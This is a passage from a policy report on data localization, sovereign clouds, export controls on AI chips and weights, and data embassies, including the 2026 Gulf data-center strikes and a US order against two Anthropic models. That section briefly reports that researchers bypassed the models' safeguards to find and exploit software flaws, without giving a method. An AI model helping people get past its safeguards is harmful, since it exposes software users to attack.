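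The technical part of the suggestion is more plausible. Sakurai writes that the chip maker knows either the key that signs a machine's reports or the secret behind it. A government with that key could forge reports, but it could not directly read a running machine, because AMD's chips, for example, generate a fresh random memory key for each virtual machine. To get a customer's data, the government would also need someone to send it to a false machine. An American cloud provider could do that under a court order, though no such case is public.

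For an American AI company, this risk adds little, because its government can already give it orders directly. It matters more to a customer that chose a European provider to escape American jurisdiction. The provider may have no US business, but if it runs its service on Nvidia and Intel chips, it still depends on two American companies to prove that prompts are safe from its staff.

The hospital could instead run an open model such as Kimi K3 on its own servers. It would still have to trust that the chips contain no back door, but it would know who controls the building without an attestation report.

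## Rules that keep data inside a country

Many governments require companies to keep certain data inside the country, or to meet conditions before sending it abroad. Under these rules, a server's location matters, even though confidential computing is meant to make it matter less. The rules limit where a hospital or bank may send its prompts. They also influence where AI companies put their weights, because processing a prompt inside a country requires a copy of the weights there.

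### Localization, residency and sovereignty

Four terms describe how data is tied to a place or an owner, and companies selling cloud services often blur them.

| Term | Where it comes from | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data localization | A law | Which data companies must store or process in the country | Who runs the servers |
| Data residency | A provider's promise | Where the provider stores a customer's data | Where the model processes it |
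| Inference residency | A provider's promise | Where the model itself runs | Where other steps take place, such as opening a file |
| Sovereignty | The ownership and control of the service | Whether a foreign state can give orders to whoever controls the data | Where the servers are, and how secure they are |

A bank in Dubai that uses an American company's local servers has data residency without sovereignty. Estonia, by contrast, has sovereignty over some data it stores abroad. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps backups of important state records in a "data embassy" there, a server room with immunity much like that of an embassy building.

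### EU transfer rules after Schrems II

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't generally require companies to keep personal data in Europe. It sets conditions for sending data out, and a company that wants to do so works through them in order:

1. It checks whether the European Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the destination. If so, the transfer can go ahead.
2. Otherwise it usually signs a standard contract in which the recipient promises European levels of protection.
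3. It examines whether the destination's government could override that contract, for example through surveillance without proper limits or remedies.
4. If the government could, the company adds protections that keep the data out of its reach, or doesn't send the data.

The last two steps come from Schrems II, the EU Court of Justice's July 2020 ruling on Facebook's data transfers to the United States. The court struck down the Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision for certified American companies, because it found that US surveillance under Section 702 went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court.

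In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted encrypted storage as sufficient protection in such a case if the keys stay with the European customer. It could not think of any effective technical measure for a cloud service that needs to read the data. This includes AI models, which need readable prompts.

In July 2023 the Commission replaced the Privacy Shield with the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, after the United States set up a new court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. The General Court held that the new US court was independent enough, and that agencies don't need approval before collecting data in bulk as long as judges can review the collection afterwards.

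The ruling gives limited assurance because the General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of the US oversight board meant to check how the framework works, leaving it without a quorum. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. If that court strikes down the framework, European customers of American AI services will have to go back to examining each transfer.

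Regulators have already applied the transfer rules to inference traffic. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content, because it sent German users' data to China without convincing evidence of equivalent protection. A month earlier, Ireland's regulator had fined TikTok €530 million, mainly over data that staff in China could read remotely. Under EU law, letting a company abroad read data can count as a transfer, wherever the data is stored.

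### China's export reviews

China combines localization with government review. Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal data and "important data" in mainland China. Other companies may send data abroad, but the procedure depends on how much they send and how sensitive it is.

Under China's March 2024 rules, a company needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China to export any important data, meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. It also needs one if it has exported ordinary personal data on more than a million people, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000, since 1 January of the current year. For smaller amounts of personal data, it can file a standard contract or obtain a certificate instead, and ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people is exempt.

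Health records count as sensitive. A Chinese hospital that sends more than 10,000 patients' letters to a foreign model in one year needs the government's assessment, and a hospital that sends even one letter normally needs the contract or certificate. The rules also exempt personal data that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, as long as it adds no Chinese personal or important data. A company running a model in China can therefore usually send the data in a foreign customer's prompts back abroad without a review.

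Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American company with servers there could receive a US warrant that it can't obey without breaking Chinese law.

### The UAE's rules for banks

Banks in the UAE need the central bank's approval and the customer's written consent to share confidential customer data abroad, according to Chambers' *Customer data protection in the UAE banking sector*. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that the data could come up in foreign legal proceedings. Banks must also avoid outsourcing to countries that protect confidential data less well or might obstruct the central bank's supervision.

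These conditions make foreign AI services awkward for a bank to use. Even if the central bank approved one, the bank would also need consent from every customer whose details an employee might paste into a prompt. Running the model in the UAE avoids the problem.

### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025. It restricts who can access the data but lets companies store it in most of the world. It covers deals that give access to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to companies and people closely tied to them.

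The rule applies above certain amounts, such as health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans or genetic data on more than 100. It bans selling such data to the six countries outright. A company may still hire a supplier or employee with ties to those countries if the company meets government security requirements. Encrypting the data or removing names doesn't exempt it.

In one of the rule's examples, an American company trains an AI chatbot on bulk health data. The company may not sell access to buyers linked to the six countries if it knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce that data. The rule can therefore restrict access to a model because of the data stored in its weights.

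| Regime | Data it covers | Main way to send data abroad | Pressure to run models locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Personal data | An adequacy decision, or a contract plus an assessment | Low for US services while the framework stands |
| China | Personal data above set amounts, and important data | Government assessment, standard contract or certificate | High for hospitals and critical infrastructure |
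| UAE banking | Confidential customer data | Central bank approval and the customer's written consent | High |
| United States | Bulk data on Americans, and some government-related data | No permission needed outside the six countries | Almost none |

### The case for keeping data at home

Supporters of localization want their own courts, police and regulators to have access to the data. In 2018 an Indian government committee led by the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna argued that local storage would spare investigators the slow process of asking a foreign government for help. The committee said it would also make the country less dependent on undersea cables, reduce foreign surveillance and support a domestic AI industry. The same year, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store payment data only in India because it wanted "unfettered supervisory access".

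The need for supervision is a strong argument for keeping data inside a country. If a Dubai bank's chatbot starts giving customers harmful advice, the central bank can send inspectors to a data center in Abu Dhabi but not to one in Virginia.

Foreign surveillance is only a limited reason to keep AI traffic inside a country. TLS already hides the content of prompts from the states they pass through, and localization doesn't remove the power of the provider's home state. Localization can still deny transit states the metadata and any encrypted copies they might store. For example, prompts sent from Dubai to a cluster in Abu Dhabi may never cross a foreign cable.

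### Two governments instead of one

An American warrant can compel an American company to hand over data it stores anywhere in the world, as Microsoft's legal director in France conceded before the French Senate. If such a company moves a customer's data from Virginia to Abu Dhabi to satisfy a localization rule, the Emirati government gains power over the data while the American government keeps the power it already had.

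Some regulators adopt localization rules to gain access to data, and that access may be the main danger for a journalist or dissident. Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê argued in *Data Nationalism* (2015) that localization makes domestic surveillance easier and gives criminals a more valuable target by gathering data in fewer places.

Apple's experience in China supports the first part of their argument. In 2018, to comply with Chinese law, Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a local partner owned by the government of Guizhou province, and moved the encryption keys to China as well. This removed a legal obstacle that had protected those users. US law had restricted Apple from handing over their data, but Chinese authorities could now ask the partner for it instead, The New York Times reported in 2021. The newspaper found no proof that the government had obtained data this way, and Apple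 said it had never compromised its users' security.

### Sovereign clouds as a reply

Sovereign clouds are supposed to address the objection about the foreign technology company's home state by putting the service under local control. They differ in how much control the company gives up.

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. The system is separate from the rest of AWS, and German companies run it with staff who live in the EU. This design makes it harder for Amazon's headquarters to access data secretly. But Amazon owns the German companies, so an American court could find that Amazon controls the data and must hand it over under a US warrant.

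S3NS, which is owned by the French defense company Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France. In December 2025 it obtained SecNumCloud, a French security label that limits non-European shareholders to 24 percent each and 39 percent together. Google therefore neither owns nor runs the service, and a US warrant served on Google should produce little data. S3NS still needs Google's software updates, which a US sanctions order could stop.

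The UAE's central bank has launched a "sovereign financial cloud" with Core42, part of G42. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Sovereign financial cloud launch prompts UAE firms to rethink cloud* see it as building the regulator's access into the systems that financial firms use. The cloud reduces dependence on foreign providers, but it strengthens the objection about concentration because it puts many firms' data with one state-backed company.

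Unlike ordinary cloud storage, a sovereign cloud for AI needs a model, and the most capable ones belong to American companies. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced plans to offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's technology. The more independent such an operator is, the better it protects German prompts from American orders, but the less control OpenAI has over the machines that hold its weights.

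### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Localization can also make it harder to keep a service running during a war. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. According to Amazon's first account, reported in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, "objects" hit an AWS data center in the UAE on the afternoon of 1 March and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators.

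AWS later confirmed that drones had struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting damaged equipment. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

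AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centers with separate buildings and power supplies. The zones back each other up and lie within 100 kilometers of each other, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*. This design works well if failures are independent. If each zone had a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least two of three would fail that year is

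3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. A war breaks the assumption of independence, because drones that can reach one zone can reach the others. In the UAE, two of the three zones were badly impaired within days.

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists outages at three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), two payment platforms and the ride-hailing service Careem. Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, while Chan called it localized and limited. Every company Christian names operates in the Gulf, so the evidence fits a severe regional failure better than a global one.

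The damage took far longer to repair than an ordinary outage:

| Date in 2026 | State of the two AWS regions |
|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Strikes impair two of three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain |
| April | Disruption of a second Bahraini zone takes the whole region offline |
| 30 April | AWS expects repairs in the UAE to take several months. It lists 37 services there as disrupted |
| 15 September | AWS declares data held only in one UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, impossible to restore |

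The April entry comes from Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), and the service count comes from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS suspended some billing in the spring. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* noted that a shaky truce and a chip shortage could both delay the repairs. More than six months after the first strike, AWS still had no date for restoring the UAE region and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

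In the UAE, AWS gave up only on data that customers had kept in a single zone, so a bank with copies in all three zones could obey a localization rule and still have a chance of recovering its data. In Bahrain, the damage exceeded what AWS had designed its backups to withstand, and even customers who had spread their data across every local zone lost it unless they had another copy elsewhere. Most customers in both countries had already moved by September, using backups or data they could still reach.

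### The central bank's temporary permission

On 5 March, Khaled Balama, the governor of the UAE's central bank, said that banks were operating "without disruption nationwide" (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*). His statement seems inconsistent with the outages at three of the country's largest banks, although he may have meant that the payment system as a whole still worked.

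Five days later, Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the central bank had issued short-term "no-objection certificates", which let banks move some data to foreign data centers. No other Gulf state had relaxed its rules in this way.

Bank executives gave Unlock Blockchain a narrower account, in which each bank had to apply for permission to run its emergency backup systems abroad and the central bank decided case by case, without naming preferred countries. Some banks had applied even though the strikes hadn't affected them. The executives didn't describe a permanent change of policy, and the number of banks that received approval is not public.

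Christian writes that customers under residency rules could not legally move their data and had to wait. The certificates show that this overstates the limits on banks, at least after the first days. It may have been true for hospitals and government agencies, since no similar permission for them is public.

A waiver issued after an attack comes too late to copy data out of a building that has already burned or lost power. On 17 February 2022, a week before the Russian invasion, Ukraine's parliament allowed public bodies to store data in foreign clouds, and ministries then copied large amounts abroad. A central bank could likewise let banks keep encrypted backups in another country in peacetime and hold the keys itself. It would also need a copy of the keys abroad, perhaps in an embassy, because a strike that destroyed the original data could also destroy the keys stored at home.

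*UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that in September the UAE's central bank tightened its rules on outages and business continuity and set a four-hour deadline for reporting major disruptions. Faster reporting helps a regulator respond, but protecting the data requires a copy stored out of range of an attack.

Inference is easier to move than stored data, because a model in Frankfurt can answer a Dubai bank's prompt without the bank having to prepare its archives for a move. A localization rule removes that option. If drones disable the UAE cluster, a bank that must process prompts locally loses its AI service even though the same model is still running elsewhere.

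### OpenAI's inference residency in the UAE

Fast Company Middle East's *The Gulf's AI maturity test, according to OpenAI* reports that compliance teams at Gulf banks ask both where an AI service stores data and where it processes it. OpenAI answered the storage and processing questions at different times.

OpenAI began offering data storage in the UAE in October 2025, according to a dated update to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that, at about that time, the United States was still the only place where customers could require the model itself to run. OpenAI extended this option to Europe in January 2026 and to the UAE by June. It publicized the UAE service in August, so some reports date the launch to that month.

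The models on offer have changed several times, so older articles now give the wrong list. OpenAI's help pages for ChatGPT and its documentation for developers show this sequence:

| Version of the page, 2026 | Product | Models that run in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | ChatGPT and developer platform | GPT-5.2 only |
| 31 August | ChatGPT and developer platform | GPT-5.2 only |
| 30 October | ChatGPT | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna |
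| 23 November | Developer platform | GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| 26 November | ChatGPT | The GPT-5.6 family |

ChatGPT customers in the UAE now have a wider choice of GPT-5.6 models than developers do. The family also includes Sol and Terra, so OpenAI has probably placed copies of both models' weights in the UAE since October. Customers in the United States and Europe can use GPT-6 models with regional processing.

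The UAE has consistently had older models. At the end of August 2026, its only choice was still GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. Either caution about theft or a shortage of local accelerators could explain the delay.

Some features are unavailable to these customers, including OpenAI's internal search index, improved memory and workspace agents. Image generation was listed as unsupported in October but no longer is. Other features work but can send data out of the country.

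| Stays in the UAE | May leave the UAE |
|---|---|
| Stored conversations, files and their backups | Text extraction from PDF and Word files |
| The model's work on prompts and files | Routing requests and coordinating steps between services |
| | Logins, billing, analytics and workspace settings |
| | Web searches and data sent to outside apps |

Text extraction matters most because it requires the readable document. If a bank employee attaches a loan application as a PDF, a computer abroad may open it and extract the text before a GPU in the UAE processes any of it. OpenAI says that not all processing stays in the region. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* described the service as keeping model execution "entirely within national borders", which is accurate for the GPUs, but it wrongly suggested that the processing never leaves the country.

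Employees could avoid this step by pasting text instead of attaching a file, but the request might still pass through a router or a decrypting server abroad. The setting applies only to new conversations, so a bank that turns it on can't assume it covers older chats.

Developers who choose a region outside the United States must also accept limits on what OpenAI keeps in its abuse-monitoring logs. The logs generally exclude their prompts and answers, with exceptions such as images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child abuse. Leaving a prompt out of the logs may protect it from legal orders better than its location does, because governments cannot obtain a copy that nobody kept.

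Customers can also encrypt stored content with their own keys. OpenAI supports the key management services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a customer with a different system has to copy its keys into one of them. A UAE bank that did so would depend on a second American company for its keys, so this feature doesn't provide sovereignty either.

### Local prompts and copies of weights

A rule that keeps a bank's prompts inside a country can protect the bank's customers from foreign governments, but it also requires a copy of the model's weights in that country. RAND advises companies to keep few copies, and an additional one can increase the risk that a foreign government will steal the model.

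OpenAI lists seven regions where it offers local storage but not local processing. If customers there demanded local processing too, OpenAI would need to keep weights in at least seven more countries. Going from three independent sites to ten, each with the 1 percent annual risk assumed earlier, would raise the chance of at least one theft from about 3 to 9.6 percent a year.

The conflict arises only when a rule covers processing. If a law requires a local copy of stored records but lets companies process them elsewhere, the model weights can stay outside the country. Regulators could often get the supervision they want this way, because their inspectors could still reach the records. They would have to accept that a foreign server briefly reads the prompt, and European regulators found that technology alone could not make that step safe.

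An AI company and its customer could also divide the work between a local model and a foreign one. A bank could use a small or older model in Abu Dhabi for customer files and send questions without personal data to the newest model abroad. But employees will sometimes pick the wrong model. Software can remove names before a prompt leaves the country, but a rare illness or an unusual transaction may still identify someone.

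Running an open model inside a country to keep data there doesn't add a risk of weight theft, because the weights are already public. Telnyx's *UAE Data Residency and AI Inference Now Live* advertises Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 running in Dubai, without sending prompts or answers to the United States or Europe for processing. The operator could still alter the model or read the prompts, so customers need to know who runs the machines.

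Countries can reduce the number of copies of a model's weights by accepting each other's data centers. OpenAI treats the European Economic Area and Switzerland as one region, so a single well-guarded site could serve customers in 31 countries, and a second could take over if the first failed. A group of Gulf states could agree to do the same, but their sites would still be in range of the same drones. The agreement would therefore do more to protect the weights than to keep the service running, unless it also included a country farther away.

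## Export controls and agreements between states on where weights may go

A localization rule can require an AI company to put a copy of its weights in a country. But the company's home state can forbid the export of chips or weights, or allow it only under certain conditions. Two governments can also agree on how one will treat servers that belong to the other.

### How an export license protects a site abroad

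An export control is a law that requires a company to get a license from its government before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles most licenses for commercial technology. American controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country, so a buyer in Abu Dhabi may need an American license to resell a controlled accelerator abroad.

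The government can therefore ask the buyer, in return for the chips, to vet its staff, guard the building, admit auditors and promise not to resell. If the buyer breaks a condition, the government can impose penalties and refuse the next shipment. That threat works only while the buyer wants more chips, because those already delivered keep running. Most buyers come back for more, since accelerators become outdated within a few years.

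### Chips, weights and remote access

A chip license controls where models can run, but a foreign data center also needs the weights, which a company can send over a network. Remote access requires moving neither chips nor weights, because the customer connects to chips or a model already running elsewhere.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has long controlled chips according to who buys them as well as where they go. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license for advanced chips even if its data center is in another country.

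For years, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in a third country even when US export controls barred it from buying them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network.

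The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. It requires a license for chips bound for a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

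| What a state can control | Example | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shipping accelerators to Abu Dhabi | License needed for many countries, and for Chinese companies anywhere |
| Weights | Copying a model to a cluster in Abu Dhabi | No general license requirement |
| Renting chips remotely | A Chinese company trains a model on a Malaysian cluster | License needed for the chips if the data center supplies more than the threshold |
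| Using a model remotely | A German hospital sends a prompt | No general requirement, but Commerce imposed one on Anthropic for 18 days in June |

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States first controlled exports of model weights in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, argued that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

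The U.S. export control on model weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Reaching that threshold would take ten thousand H100 chips nine or ten months at realistic efficiency. Weights that a developer had deliberately published were exempt, since a license can't restrict a file that anyone can download.

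The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule also set out unusually detailed conditions for "validated end users", companies that Commerce would approve in advance to receive chips for data centers abroad.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Location of weights | Only in listed partner countries, or at a secured site elsewhere that a company from one of those countries owns or operates. Never in China or another arms-embargoed state |
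| Premises | No windows in server areas, and either constant guard patrols or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response |
| Staff | Vetting for anyone with unescorted access, and no one who has worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed state |
| Audits | A yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor, and access for the bureau to records and facilities |
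| Resale | No transfer of chips to companies from arms-embargoed states without permission, and a count of the chips at each site twice a year |
| Storage of weights | Devices that hold no other organization's data, with limits on how fast data can leave |

Under the last condition, if someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface, such as one that only returns answers to prompts. Extracting a model the size of Kimi K3 (1.4 terabytes) in six months would require about 320 megabytes an hour, some 800 times RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. The American test was therefore milder than RAND's limit, though it applied to many more kinds of connection.

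Most of the conditions address China rather than the host state. The staffing rules barred former Chinese intelligence officers from working unescorted in the data center but placed no such restriction on former Emirati officers. The company also had to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips", but the conditions do not explain how a private firm could stop the host government's police from taking them. The requirement that a company from a partner country own or operate the site helps more, because local officials would then have no local operator to instruct.

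### The withdrawal of the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The rule remained in place for the next 18 months. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce's announced decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

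The withdrawal of the 2025 rule also affected cloud services. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that, under that rule, Commerce presumed some cloud services for Chinese AI developers would lead to an illegal export of weights. Without that presumption, Chinese developers could again rent chips abroad until the November 2026 rule.

That same November rule formally rescinded most of the 2025 rule, including the category for model weights. No general US rule now requires a license to send a closed model's weights abroad, so OpenAI can normally decide for itself whether to copy a new model to Abu Dhabi. An American company still can't send weights to a sanctioned buyer or knowingly support certain military uses, and the Commerce Department can require a license from an individual company by letter.

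### Chips for G42 and Humain

The US government still had influence over the Gulf through chips, because older rules required a license for every advanced accelerator sold to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. That is enough for a data center of about 100 megawatts in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42 had asked for 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

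Commerce made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. US law keeps most licensing information confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the terms covered model weights, local staff or only where the chips were. By July 2026 G42 had received no more than a "first batch".

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of favored countries, mostly close American allies (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). Commerce trusts most allies in this group as a whole, but for the UAE it keeps the license requirement for advanced chips and exempts only listed buyers.

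- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive chips without a license. Other state-owned companies can't.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so until 6 April 2027. After that they must have become American companies or have obtained a new approval.
- Eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) can do so with no end date, and so can their subsidiaries.

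The July list included Microsoft, which serves Anthropic's models from the UAE, but not Anthropic itself. Other companies can apply, and Commerce promises to decide within 30 days, based partly on the applicant's record of complying with export rules.

The list of approved buyers is unusual because the UAE, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes, belongs to none of the four international groups in which states coordinate their export controls. The rule relies instead on trust in named buyers, but it contains no equivalent of the 2025 conditions on windows, guards, staff or the storage of weights. An approved buyer must be the final recipient and user of the chips, and general bans on certain uses still apply.

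There are therefore few public conditions for these sites. The only detailed list of them comes from a rule that Commerce never enforced, the terms of the November 2025 licenses are secret, and the July 2026 text mainly establishes who may buy.

### Is the easing safe?

Just Security's article makes the fullest case against the July rule. It argues that the United States gave up license conditions, its main way of monitoring Gulf sites, without getting visible new security commitments in return. Those conditions had limited Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in the UAE. The article also predicts that weights will become harder to protect from theft because US officials now have less information and legal authority there, and it says the rule encourages companies to build within range of Iranian drones.

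Critics are more suspicious because of G42's alleged history of technology transfers to China, cited in The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). Just Security notes that the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The purchase makes the government's assurances harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that anyone traded chips for money.

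Commerce defends the rule mainly by pointing to the US alliance with the UAE. The UAE helped the United States during the war with Iran, has put more than $1 trillion into the American economy by Commerce's count, and runs its own system of export controls. An American export control officer in the country works with local authorities to check on sensitive goods. The rule also gives G42 a reason to become an American company, which would put it directly under American law.

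Supporters of wider exports also make a commercial argument. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that strict American limits would drive other countries toward Chinese suppliers. G42's history suggests that limits can also push companies away from Chinese suppliers. In late 2023, its chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

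One of the critics' objections is now much weaker than when they wrote. The November rule on remote access applies worldwide, and the July approvals expressly don't override the part of the regulations that contains it. G42 should therefore need a license for new chips if it plans to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Enforcing this will be difficult because a customer can hide its real owner. The Capitol Forum also reports that the bureau's chief considers enforcement understaffed.

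The objection about weights is stronger. An officer in Abu Dhabi can count chips and notice if a rack has disappeared, but copying a model leaves every chip in place. Commerce's defense therefore addresses concerns about chip smuggling much better than concerns about weight theft. The main remaining protection for the weights is the AI company's own precautions, including any contract it has signed with the operator.

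### The order that switched off two Anthropic models

A home state can also use export controls to cut off foreign users of a service that is already running. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

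The letter reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic switches off both models |
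| 26 June | Commerce allows Mythos 5 for selected American organizations and their foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls, as Reuters reported in Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available worldwide again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* |

The legal basis is doubtful. The letter treated answering a foreign user's prompt as an export, but for 17 years the bureau had held in published opinions that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had none. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads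 the bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

If the German hospital had used Fable 5, it would have lost the model for almost three weeks. As with sanctions, neither server location nor encryption would have helped. The hospital's best protection would have been a second model to switch to, ideally one from another country or an open model on its own machines.

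The episode also gives host states a new reason to ask for a copy of the weights that they can run themselves, rather than rely on a rented service. They have now seen the US government switch off a model worldwide. An AI company that provided such a copy would lose control of it.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Export controls bind the company and its buyers but not the host government. To bind the host government, the home state needs a promise from it. The most developed form of such a promise is the agreement behind a data embassy, such as Estonia's in Luxembourg.

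Estonia built the first data embassy, a guarded data center in Luxembourg, because it feared losing its records in an invasion or a cyberattack. Its government relies on digital registers with no paper equivalent, so losing the land register could leave people unable to prove what they own. The data center now holds copies of ten important databases, including the population, business and land registers.

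The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg borrows from diplomatic law. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the server room without Estonia's consent, and its courts may not search or seize the equipment or the data. Luxembourg still owns the surrounding territory and supplies the building. The two countries needed a special treaty because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations was written to protect diplomatic missions and their archives, and it is unclear whether a server room without diplomats would qualify.

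Estonia runs little risk under this arrangement. Luxembourg is a fellow member of the EU and NATO and would gain almost nothing from reading Estonian land records. Estonia keeps the originals at home and mainly wants the copies to survive. But an AI company in the Gulf worries less about losing its model than about someone secretly copying it.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law and private companies

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would extend the idea from government records to commercial data centers. It describes three arrangements.

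| Type of hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services | The foreign state's, with immunities set by treaty |
| Extended | An approved operator, which can serve customers | The foreign state's, under an agreement between the two governments |
| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi service provider | That of a foreign state the Saudi authorities have designated |

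An American AI company's weights would fit best in an extended hub, where the company could run its model near Riyadh and the Saudi government would promise to leave the data under American law. Estonia's agreement is not a precedent for this, because it covers a state's own data. Ordinary diplomatic immunity is also a poor fit, because the Vienna Convention protects premises used for a diplomatic mission, which does not include selling AI services to banks.

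Two governments could in principle agree to protect a private company's servers by granting them immunity. They would have to settle which rooms and machines the immunity covers, who may enter in a fire, and what happens if the company commits a crime there. The host would also give up powers it may want. For example, the UAE's central bank wants to inspect the systems that banks rely on, and immunity from inspection would prevent this.

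Immunity from the host state doesn't protect customers from the provider's home state. Even a virtual hub under German law would be subject to an American warrant if an American parent company controlled the provider.

### When the host breaks its promise

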